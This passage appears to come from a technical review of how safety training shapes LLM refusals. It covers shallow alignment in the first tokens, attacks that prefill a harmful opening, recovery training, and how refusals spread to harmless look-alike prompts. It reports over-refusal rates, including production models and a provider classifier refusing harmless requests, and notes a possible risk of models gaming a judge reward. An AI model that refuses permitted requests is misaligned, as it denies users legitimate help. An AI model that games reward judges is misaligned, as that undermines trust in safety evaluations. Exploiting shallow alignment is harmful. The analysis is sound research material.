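Wang and colleagues first ran SFT on about 3,500 examples, then reinforcement learning with roughly five harmless prompts for every two harmful ones. Each cell shows the percentage of safe responses to harmful prompts, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

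| Model | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.7 / 6.0 | 96.0 / 16.3 | 98.9 / 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9 / 5.1 | 97.2 / 15.0 | 99.0 / 4.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.8 / 5.9 | 97.6 / 17.0 | 98.6 / 5.8 |

SFT made the models much safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Reinforcement learning then removed the extra refusals and made the models slightly safer still.

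The true increase in over-refusal is probably larger, because the harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench and a harder part of OR-Bench is one of the five over-refusal tests. On the other four tests, the average refusal rate rose from 2.6% to 6.0% for the 4B model, from 2.6% to 4.1% for the 8B model and from 3.5% to 5.5% for the 14B model. Judge models from the Qwen3Guard family both supplied the rewards and marked the tests, so the trained models may have learned to produce what Qwen3Guard scores highly. Their average scores on maths and science were 1 to 2.5 points lower than those of the untrained models with the same lookup tool.

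Safety was more than 10 points lower at all three sizes when reinforcement learning was used without the SFT stage or the lookup tool. This makes sense, since a model can earn a reward for refusing only if it sometimes refuses, and the scores are zero if all eight responses comply.

Wang and colleagues also modified GRPO to stop it from favouring rule lookups just because they were common. The good safety results don't depend on this change, since plain GRPO with the same reward did slightly better on both safety (99.1%) and over-refusal (4.4%) on the 4B model. The modified version did better on general reasoning (79.1% against 76.5%).

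In another of their experiments, a small penalty had a large effect. They deducted 0.1 from the reward whenever the 4B model looked up the rules for a harmless prompt, hoping that it would look them up only when necessary. Within 50 steps, it had stopped looking them up for these prompts. GRPO's formula may explain why. If the eight responses are equally good and differ only in whether they used the lookup, dividing by the standard deviation makes the scores as large for a difference of 0.1 as for a difference of 1. A developer who adds a small deduction for a preachy tone, for example, may therefore change the model much more than intended.

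It is hard to tell how closely commercial safety training resembles these experiments. Wang and colleagues base their reward on rule-based rewards, a method that Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024. They also cite deliberative alignment, another OpenAI method, which uses SFT on reasoning about safety rules and then reinforcement learning. So OpenAI, at least, has published safety methods of this general type, but those publications don't show how heavily it penalises harmful answers or unnecessary refusals when training its current models.

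## Why safety training changes the first words most

A reward or a penalty applies to every token of a response, but safety training changes the opening words most. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, with their base models and found that the predictions differed mainly over the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment. A model with shallow safety alignment can do well on ordinary safety tests and still write harmful text if a response gets past its opening words.

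### A few words that decide the response

For their main measurement, Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every token of the answers, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the chat model's prediction and the base model's. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

The refusals were also very uniform. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable". To see how much these words matter, Qi and colleagues made the base models, which had no safety training, start their replies with a refusal. The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful.

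| Opening words | Llama 2 base model | Gemma base model |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and the base models had already learned this from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

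The losses don't discourage this shortcut. Suppose training lowers the probability of the first token of a harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.0005 and leaves the other 199 predictions unchanged. The log-probability of the answer falls by 6.9. DPO and NPO depend only on this total, so the loss is the same as if the fall of 6.9 were spread across all 200 tokens.

Newer models show a similar pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 within 20 tokens (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*).

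The pattern also appears outside safety training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on maths problems changes predictions most near the start of a response, with a smaller rise at the end. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability on a single first token when it answers maths questions, while the base model spreads it more widely. An explanation that applies only to refusals is therefore probably incomplete.

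### Confident predictions leave little gradient

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the fact that a model finds the rest of a response easier to predict once the response has begun. In the logit gradient $e_y - \pi$, the entry for the token itself is the prediction error, $1 - \pi(y)$, and the other entries add up to minus the same amount. The length of the gradient therefore lies within a narrow range:

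$$1 - \pi(y) \;\le\; \lVert e_y - \pi \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\big(1 - \pi(y)\big)$$

Suppose a refusal reads "I cannot fulfill your request", and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.10, so the error is 0.90. For "request", the probability may be 0.95 and the error only 0.05. Rewarding the refusal then pushes the logit for "I" eighteen times as strongly as the logit for "request".

Lyu and colleagues derive a looser version of this bound. They assume that, after some position in the response, the model gives each correct next token a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. They call this autoregressive consistency. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits, then

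$$\lVert J \rVert_F^2 < 2\varepsilon$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert J \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the parameters move the logits, each late token adds at most $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/(1-\varepsilon)$ to the size of the SFT gradient. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is $0.33C$. The inequality for $e_y - \pi$ gives a limit of $0.07C$ for the same token, so late tokens should matter even less than the paper's bound suggests.

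### Late tokens in a harmful answer

The same applies to penalties. Once a harmful answer is well under way, the model may predict its next word with a probability of 0.95, so a penalty lowers that word's logit by only 0.05 times the step size.

The effect of a reward weakens as the rewarded word becomes more likely, because the error shrinks, whereas the effect of a constant penalty grows as the penalised word becomes less likely. The following example uses free logits, penalties of size 1 and two possible next words.

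| Number of penalties | Word that starts at 0.95 | Word that starts at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.91 | Below 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.72 | Below 0.01 |
| 14 | 0.04 | Below 0.01 |

The confident prediction barely changes over the first five penalties, then drops sharply between the tenth and the fourteenth. In a real DPO run, it may never reach that drop. If the opening words widen the margin quickly, the DPO weight can shrink before the later words have changed much.

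DPO has an additional effect on the opening because the reward and the penalty both act on the prediction of the first token where the two responses differ. Only one of them acts directly on each later prediction.

### Does the explanation fit the measurements?

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the average probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions but levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1.

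This makes the bound uninformative. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it only guarantees that $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$ is below 1, which is true of every softmax distribution, however uncertain. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements support only a "soft" version of their assumption. They note that a probability of 0.5 is high for ordinary language, since a writer can usually phrase the same thing in several ways. That's fair, but a fall in error from 0.90 to 0.50 is much smaller than a fall to 0.05.

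The number of late tokens also matters. In a 100-token refusal, five opening tokens with an error of 0.90 each have a total error of 4.5. The other 95 have a total of 4.75 if each error is 0.05, and 47.5 if each is 0.50. The late tokens could therefore supply most of the gradient. However, their contributions may partly cancel across refusals because the later wording varies, while nearly all refusals begin with the same few words. This repeated opening is probably important to the explanation, but the bound doesn't account for it.

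The proof also covers training only while the parameters stay close to where they began. The basic bound applies at the start. To extend it, Lyu and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ grow with the total distance $S$ that the parameters move:

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{now}}} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{start}}} + \alpha S$$

where $\alpha$ depends on $C$ and on the curvature of the predictions. If $\varepsilon$ starts at 0.05 and $\alpha S$ reaches 0.2, the limit on $\varepsilon$ is 0.18. If $\alpha S$ reaches 0.8, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The theorem avoids this by requiring a smaller learning rate for a longer run, so it can't show that late predictions stay put in a run with large updates. It also assumes plain gradient descent, which developers rarely use.

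Qi and colleagues' measurements provide better evidence for the general idea. They recorded the loss and gradient at each position while further fine-tuning Llama 2's chat model. Both were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most. This fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals instead of creating them, but large errors came with large gradients, as the softmax formula predicts.

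Bach and colleagues argue instead that early tokens get stronger gradients because they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. The second reason is plausible, since the network's computations at early positions feed into the losses at later ones. The first is less convincing, because a transformer's prediction for the fiftieth token passes through the same number of layers as its prediction for the first, so a longer context doesn't by itself weaken the gradient. Their KL measurements show where the model changed but can't separate these causes from the effect of confidence.

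### When harm is already decided

Reinforcement learning can neglect later tokens for a reason that has nothing to do with how predictable they are. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) considers a model that samples its own responses and gets a score for how harmful each one is. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. The contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of the average harm is

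$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

The covariance is zero if the choice of token makes no difference to the expected harm. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.6 and complies, starting with "Sure", with probability 0.4, and that every continuation after "Sure" is equally harmful. The first token decides the outcome, and later tokens get no gradient from the harm score, even if the model spreads its probability over many options for them.

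Now suppose that, after "Sure", there is a 10% chance of a word like "However" that halves the expected harm. The second token then gets some signal. Young measures the signal a token can get by the variance in expected harm that it accounts for. That variance is 0.217 for the first token and 0.009 for the second, so most of the possible signal is still at the first token.

Young goes too far in concluding that standard training objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. In the example, the model sometimes turns back, and training can build on those cases. The formula also assumes that responses are sampled from the current model. Young applies the conclusion to DPO, but DPO on a fixed dataset adjusts the probability of every token in both the preferred and rejected responses, whether or not the harm is already decided.

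Later predictions can change even when they get no gradient of their own, because all positions share parameters. Young shows that once a response's harmfulness has been determined, these changes are uncorrelated with harm. A large KL divergence late in a response is therefore weak evidence of safety. In Bach and colleagues' data, for example, the tokens that had a higher probability under the base model than under the chat model were mostly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting.

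Young's paper is purely theoretical, but Qi and colleagues make a compatible practical point. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely samples a response that starts badly, so reinforcement learning has few chances to penalise one. SFT rarely covers bad starts either, because people don't normally begin example refusals with part of a harmful answer.

### Teaching the model to turn back

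Qi and colleagues fill this gap with "safety recovery examples". Each contains a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer and then a refusal, and the model trains only on the refusal. The resulting text is incoherent, but it produces a large gradient late in the response, which ordinary training doesn't. After several words of a harmful answer, the refusal's first word, "I", might have a probability of 0.001, so the error is 0.999. DOOR's refusal data includes examples of this kind.

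They trained Llama 2's chat model on 256 such sets. Half the time a set was drawn, the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Ordinary instructions, with answers from the original model, got 80% of the weight in the loss. They then measured how often the model produced harmful text when a response already contained the start of a harmful answer. The training lowered this rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when the response started with 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it started with 40. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

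This is a large gain with a small drawback. As a control, Lyu and colleagues trained the same chat model on Qi and colleagues' data with and without the unsafe openings. After 25 tokens of unsafe text, the model trained on ordinary refusals failed to recover 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the model trained to recover. More refusal data alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

Recovery training works less well when the unsafe text comes later in the response, where the same model failed to recover 18.4% of the time. Lyu and colleagues lowered this to 2.7% by training on recovery at positions throughout the response. For each example, they chose the position where the model most favoured the unsafe continuation. Their measure is crude, because it counts a response as safe if a common refusal phrase appears within the next 50 tokens, even if the rest is harmful. They also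 mixed in ordinary instructions to protect helpfulness, but their main results cover only safety.

A few hundred examples may be enough for recovery training because the model already has the information it needs to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's internal states for the two become easier to separate as the response gets longer. The difference is clearest in the internal state at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Recovery training may therefore mainly connect an existing signal to refusing.

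Young proposes an objective that penalises the model whenever it fails to start refusing after unsafe text. In the ideal solution, this penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a refusal word. If the amount is 5, a probability of 0.01 rises to 0.60, but a probability of 0.0001 rises only to about 0.015. A stronger penalty would help in the second case, but it would also move the model further from its original predictions, which could damage fluency or knowledge. Young also notes that finishing a response with proper context may sometimes be safer than stopping halfway.

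### Weights and penalties at later positions

Another way to strengthen late gradients is to give some tokens more weight. A word with a probability of 0.95 would need eighteen times the weight to get the same gradient as a word with a probability of 0.10. Weighting every late token this heavily would focus much of the training on routine wording. W-DOOR avoids this by giving extra weight to words that an earlier round of safety training had made more likely, such as "cannot".

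Bach and colleagues penalise tokens instead. In harmful contexts, they find the 100 tokens whose logits in the base model most exceed those in the chat model, and add the squares of the chat model's logits for these tokens to the loss. The model also learns to imitate a teacher whose logits are

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\, z_{\text{chat}} - 0.2\, z_{\text{base}}$$

This exaggerates the differences that safety training has already made. The table shows two percentages for each model, before and after the extra training: how often it gave a harmful response that had started unsafely, and its score on MMLU, the broad knowledge exam.

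| Model | Harmful responses | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 → 0.5 | 45.0 → 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1 → 14.8 | 68.0 → 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9 → 44.3 | 71.8 → 71.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1 → 16.4 | 73.0 → 72.7 |

The gains are large on all four models, and general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, hardly changed. On Llama 2, however, Qi and colleagues' simpler recovery data did almost as well, with 0.8% harmful responses. It's unclear why the penalty works. Penalising a logit's square pulls the logit towards zero, so a token whose logit is already negative becomes *more* likely, other things being equal. The teacher may be responsible for much of the improvement. MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal, so the models may now refuse more harmless requests.

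In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) keep the standard DPO loss but change the order of the data. They measure whether the untrained model's own answer is closer to the safe or the unsafe response in each pair, and train on the easiest pairs first. Training has three stages, and each stage uses the model from the previous one as its reference.

Changing the reference model resets the DPO weight to its starting value, which restores a penalty that had faded. This might help with late tokens whose probability has only begun to fall. But each stage also brings new pairs, so the reset may matter less than it seems.

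Across Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Yi 1.5 models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, Kumar and colleagues report 13.6 percentage points fewer harmful responses to unfamiliar requests than with ordinary DPO. They also report that the safety training affected tokens beyond the first few. The models still refused almost no harmless requests on XSTest, and they kept their general ability. All the models began with their built-in refusals removed, so the results may not carry over to a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests.

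### Protecting the first words during later training

Developers often fine-tune a chat model again for a particular task, and this can wear away its refusals even if the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues reduce the damage by limiting how far the opening tokens can change. Their loss multiplies the usual SFT gradient for each token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

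where $\pi_{\text{chat}}$ is the model before the new training. This is the NPO weight turned round to restrain a reward. It starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was.

$\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token's log-probability rises by 1, its weight falls to 0.24 when $\beta_t$ is 2, but only to 0.95 when $\beta_t$ is 0.1. The model can therefore learn the new task while its opening words stay close to the original model's.

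The table shows results for Llama 2, which gave harmful responses to 1.5% of harmful requests before the new training. Each cell lists the result for ordinary SFT first, then the result for the constrained version.

| New task | Harmful responses (%) | Score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4 / 3.2 | 51.7 / 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 / 3.2 | 99.1 / 98.5 |
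| School maths | 3.3 / 2.0 | 41.7 / 37.4 |

The constraint prevented most of the loss of safety on the first two tasks, with little loss in task performance. On maths, there was much less safety loss to prevent, and the constraint removed about a quarter of the improvement over the starting score of 25.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on all three tasks left Gemma's refusals almost intact, so the constraint could make little difference. The constraint also leaves the safety training as shallow as before, because it preserves the opening refusal but doesn't teach the model to return to refusing later in a response.

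## How refusals spread to harmless prompts

A safety-trained model may answer "How do I kill a Python process?" with "I cannot", although this is a common, harmless question about how to stop a program. Safety training changes the opening words of a response most, and the model uses the same parameters to produce those words after every prompt. By the inner-product rule, a training step that makes refusal more likely after a harmful prompt also makes it more likely after any prompt the model represents similarly.

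### Training only the output layer

Suppose that training changes only the output layer and the model can either refuse or help. The model turns "How do I kill my neighbour?" into the hidden vector (1, 1) and the Python question into (1, −0.2). The first number could represent the words the two prompts share, and the second how dangerous the request is.

Rewarding a refusal of the harmful prompt, with hidden vector $h$, changes the log-odds of refusing a prompt with hidden vector $h'$ by

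$$2\eta\,(1-p)\,\langle h, h' \rangle$$

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of refusing and the probability of helping, and $p$ is the current probability of refusing the harmful prompt. The harmful prompt has an inner product of 2 with itself and 0.8 with the Python question. The Python question's push towards refusal is therefore 40% as large as the harmful prompt's, although the Python question isn't in the training data.

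The obvious fix is to add the Python question to the data with a helpful answer. This lowers the question's log-odds of refusal in proportion to 1.04, the squared length of its vector, but also lowers the harmful prompt's in proportion to 0.8. If both refusal probabilities start at 50% and the step size is 1, the harmful prompt's log-odds rise by 1.2 instead of 2, and the Python question's fall by 0.24 instead of rising by 0.8.

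| Training | Refuses the harmful prompt | Refuses the Python question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One step, harmful prompt only | 88% | 69% |
| One step, both prompts | 77% | 44% |
| Five steps, harmful prompt only | 96% | 78% |
| Five steps, both prompts | 89% | 17% |

Training on the harmless example lowers safety by 11 points after one step and by 7 after five. With enough steps the drop disappears, because the vectors for the two prompts point in different directions, so some set of output weights lets the model refuse the harmful prompt and answer the harmless one.

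This takes much longer if the vectors are close together. If the Python question had the vector (1, 0.9), the first step on both prompts would raise the log-odds of refusal by only 0.1 for the harmful prompt and by 0.09 for the Python question, even though the step includes a helpful answer to the Python question. A developer might therefore try to move the vectors apart before teaching the model to refuse.

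### Evidence from real models

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and in Llama 3 8B. They ran SFT on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless look-alikes rose together during training. By the end, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the small one to about 75%, but they refused more than 20% of the look-alikes.

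To explain this, Lu and colleagues apply Ren and Sutherland's kernel decomposition to the first token only, since that token largely decides whether a response is a refusal. They measure how strongly training on a prompt $x$ affects a prompt $x'$ by

$$\frac{\lVert K(x', x) \rVert_F}{\lVert K(x', x') \rVert_F}$$

In the toy model, the effect of the harmful prompt on the Python question is 0.8/1.04, or 0.77. For real models, researchers estimate the kernel for the most likely tokens and some of the parameters. To do this, they move the parameters slightly along the gradient of one logit at $x$ and measure how much the logits at $x'$ change.

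Lu and colleagues averaged this measure over 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary instructions. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high from the start and stayed fairly stable throughout SFT. They conclude that the base model acquires this similarity in pre-training and that SFT on refusals doesn't remove it.

The measure is a norm and has no sign, so it shows that one prompt affects another but not whether refusal becomes more or less likely. The look-alikes were also more similar to ordinary instructions than ordinary instructions were to each other. Perceived danger can't easily explain that, so the measure probably also reflects something else, perhaps the look-alikes' short, simple wording.

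Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training prompts and keep everything else. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open it legally. Before this training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused only 3.6% of the cleaned prompts. After SFT on the harmful prompts alone, it refused all the cleaned ones. When harmless data got 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71% of them.

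GPT-4o also rewrote the cleaned prompts in three stages, each further from the original wording. In the 80% run, refusals fell to 45% for the loosest rewrites, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office. The inner-product rule predicts this drop if looser wording makes the hidden vectors less similar.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026; not the Chen group that studied disentanglement) measured gradients on Llama 2 7B in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They found that the gradients of different harmful prompts were very similar, so their effects add up. This makes sense, because refusals repeat the same phrases. For harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the gradient of a refusal was closer to the harmful prompts' gradients than the gradient of the helpful answer was. Training on harmful prompts therefore tends to favour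 refusing these harmless prompts over answering them.

### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest, the best-known test of over-refusal, includes harmless prompts with wording such as "kill a process" (*CourtGuard*, 2026). *XSTest* (2023), the paper that introduced the test, warns that it can reveal weaknesses but that a good score doesn't prove much, because the prompts are short, simple English questions with no earlier conversation.

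Recent models have nearly stopped refusing harmless prompts. Jordan (2026) tested six production models in August 2026 for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer sets of harmless prompts, while the StrongREJECT prompts are harmful.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT |
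|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

These models would almost certainly answer the Python question, but they still refuse many harder look-alikes.

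The table counts only refusals the model itself wrote. For Opus 5, a separate classifier run by the provider blocked another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, almost three times as many prompts as the model refused. Retraining the model wouldn't remove these blocks. Similar blocks can affect newer Claude models. On *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of items, nearly all because of restrictions on cyber content.

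The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Over all of Jordan's prompts, a search for standard refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two judge models gave it 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%. Xue and colleagues used a phrase search, so their refusal rates are approximate.

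A model can refuse most harmful prompts without refusing many harmless ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on OR-Bench and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, while the rates for Airavata, an Indian model, were 40.7% and 11.7%. These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who saw both kinds of refusal rise together within single training runs, because finished models differ in their data and training methods. Some developers have evidently limited the spread of refusals to harmless prompts.

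Refusals can spread to harmless prompts that mention groups of people, as well as to those with words like "kill". On another test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Refusal training on hate speech is a likely cause, since hateful and harmless prompts can name the same groups.

### Separating the prompts first

Lu and colleagues' method, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), separates the hidden vectors before refusal training starts. It uses 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts. A contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of prompts from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups. For each prompt, the loss is

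$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{n} e^{\gamma\,[s_n - 0.25]_+^2} \; \sum_{m} e^{\gamma\,[0.75 - s_m]_+^2}\Big)$$

where $s_n$ is the cosine similarity to a prompt from the other group, $s_m$ is the similarity to one from the same group, and $\gamma$ is 16. The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ turn negative numbers into zero, so the loss stops pushing two groups apart once their similarity is below 0.25. Squaring the excess and exponentiating it makes the loss concentrate on the pairs that are hardest to separate.

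The two vectors in the toy model have a cosine similarity of 0.55. Lowering it to 0.25 without changing their lengths would reduce their inner product from 0.8 to 0.36. The Python question would then receive 18% of the push towards refusal instead of 40%.

DCR applies the loss at a middle layer (layer 13 in the Qwen models and 15 in Llama) and freezes all later layers. A small extra term helps preserve general ability. This stage takes less than a minute of GPU time, and the SFT described above follows unchanged. After the contrastive stage, the measured kernel similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes dropped substantially, while the other similarities changed only slightly.

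Lu and colleagues also try to prove that separating the hidden vectors must weaken the kernel. This is true if training changes only the output layer, because the kernel is then proportional to the inner product. Their general proof, however, relies on the false claim that the product of two vectors' lengths is no larger than their inner product. For the toy vectors, the product of the lengths is 1.44 and the inner product is 0.8. The measured drop is therefore better evidence than the proof.

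The table compares plain SFT, SFT with XSTest prompts and helpful answers added, and DCR. Each of the first five columns shows the percentage of look-alikes the model answered on one test. "Safe" is the percentage of safe responses to harmful prompts, and "Preferred" is how often a judge model chose a method's answers over plain SFT's.

| Model and training | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe | MMLU | Preferred |
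|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 73 | 88 | 72 | 75 | 75 | 72 | 59 | 50.0 |
| with look-alikes | 75 | 90 | 69 | 76 | 75 | 77 | 59 | 50.1 |
| DCR | 98 | 98 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 81 | 58 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 66 | 87 | 34 | 87 | 80 | 95 | 71 | 50.0 |
| with look-alikes | 74 | 89 | 53 | 85 | 83 | 95 | 72 | 49.9 |
| DCR | 93 | 96 | 71 | 94 | 91 | 94 | 70 | 45.8 |
| Llama 8B, SFT | 79 | 94 | 59 | 89 | 85 | 93 | 61 | 50.0 |
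| with look-alikes | 84 | 96 | 59 | 87 | 85 | 91 | 60 | 49.7 |
| DCR | 93 | 99 | 85 | 92 | 90 | 91 | 59 | 46.0 |

The XSTest column is the least informative, because DCR trained on those same 250 prompts. DCR improved on plain SFT by 3 to 37 points in the other four tests, which are fairer. Safety rose by 9 points on the small model and fell by 1 or 2 on the others. The small model's OR-Bench score of 83% appears as 93% in two other tables for the same settings, but a recount with two judge models gave 80%, which supports the lower figure.

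DCR somewhat reduced general ability. MMLU scores fell by 1 or 2 points, and Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%. Pushing the separation further also made the answers worse. With five passes through the contrastive data instead of three, the small model answered 99% of XSTest, but the judge chose its answers only 44.3% of the time.

Lu and colleagues also tested two methods that edit the model's internal activations. With the small model, one of them, SCANS, answered 87% of the OR-Bench prompts, more than DCR did, but its safety score was only 65%.

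### Harmless look-alikes in the training data

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, adding harmless look-alikes of harmful prompts to the SFT data had little effect, apart from a 19-point gain on OR-Bench for Qwen 7B. But the look-alikes came from XSTest, which has only 250 harmless prompts, so they made up about 1% of the training examples. The data also included 1,000 refusals, whose gradients opposed theirs.

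Chen and colleagues used a much larger share of look-alikes, 100 out of 500 examples, and compared this version of SFT with DCR on three chat models. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered, then the percentage of safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

| Training | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 90 | 26 / 96 | 20 / 96 |
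| SFT with look-alikes | 58 / 96 | 66 / 96 | 59 / 97 |
| DCR | 63 / 89 | 73 / 94 | 62 / 94 |
| SFT with look-alikes and a contrastive loss | 64 / 95 | 69 / 96 | 66 / 96 |
| Chen and colleagues' full method | 70 / 97 | 77 / 96 | 73 / 97 |

With enough look-alikes, ordinary SFT was about as good as DCR. All three models answered more OR-Bench-Hard prompts with DCR than with SFT, but DCR did better in only 7 of the 15 comparisons across five over-refusal tests, and the DCR-trained models were less safe every time. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

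More encouragingly, the fourth row shows that the two remedies work together. Adding a contrastive loss to SFT with look-alikes raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered by 3 to 7 points and lowered safety by at most one point. Chen and colleagues argue that separation isn't enough by itself, because repetitive refusals keep pushing the parameters in the same direction. In the toy model, even an 18% share of each push adds up over hundreds of harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues' full method therefore also changes the gradients of the look-alikes.

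The choice of harmless data matters more than the amount. Xue and colleagues trained the uncensored Llama 3 on refusals and either 22,000 ordinary instructions or 248 harmless examples based on the cleaned prompts.

| Harmless data | Refuses OR-Bench-Hard | Refuses school maths | Complies with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| 22,000 ordinary instructions | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
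| 248 matched examples | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

Rewarding a helpful answer to an ordinary request, such as how hurricanes form, does little to prevent refusals of the Python question, because the two prompts have little in common. The model also already answers ordinary requests confidently, so these examples produce little gradient. The matched examples counteract the refusals where they have spread, and for the same reason they make the model slightly less safe, as in the toy model.

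I doubt the difference is usually this large. Lu and colleagues also mixed refusals with about 20,000 ordinary instructions, and their models still answered most look-alikes on nearly every test. Refusing 96% of school maths problems suggests that something else went wrong in that run. Even with the matched data, the model refused more than three times as many OR-Bench-Hard prompts as it had before training.

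### Prompts with unclear intent

Contrastive training and look-alike data both require someone to label each prompt as harmful or harmless. That is easy for "How do I kill a Python process?" but not for "How do I kill a python?", which could come from someone who has found a snake in their kitchen or someone who wants to kill a neighbour's pet. Both people's prompts have the same wording and therefore the same hidden vector, so contrastive training can't separate them.

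SFT also can't teach a model to tell from the prompt alone why someone is asking. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training examples for a prompt are refusals and the rest are helpful answers. The average push on the log-odds of refusal is proportional to $q - p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of refusing, so the model settles at $p = q$. If 30% of the examples are refusals, it refuses 30% of the people who ask, whatever their reasons. Clues from earlier in the conversation could help, but only if the training data includes them.

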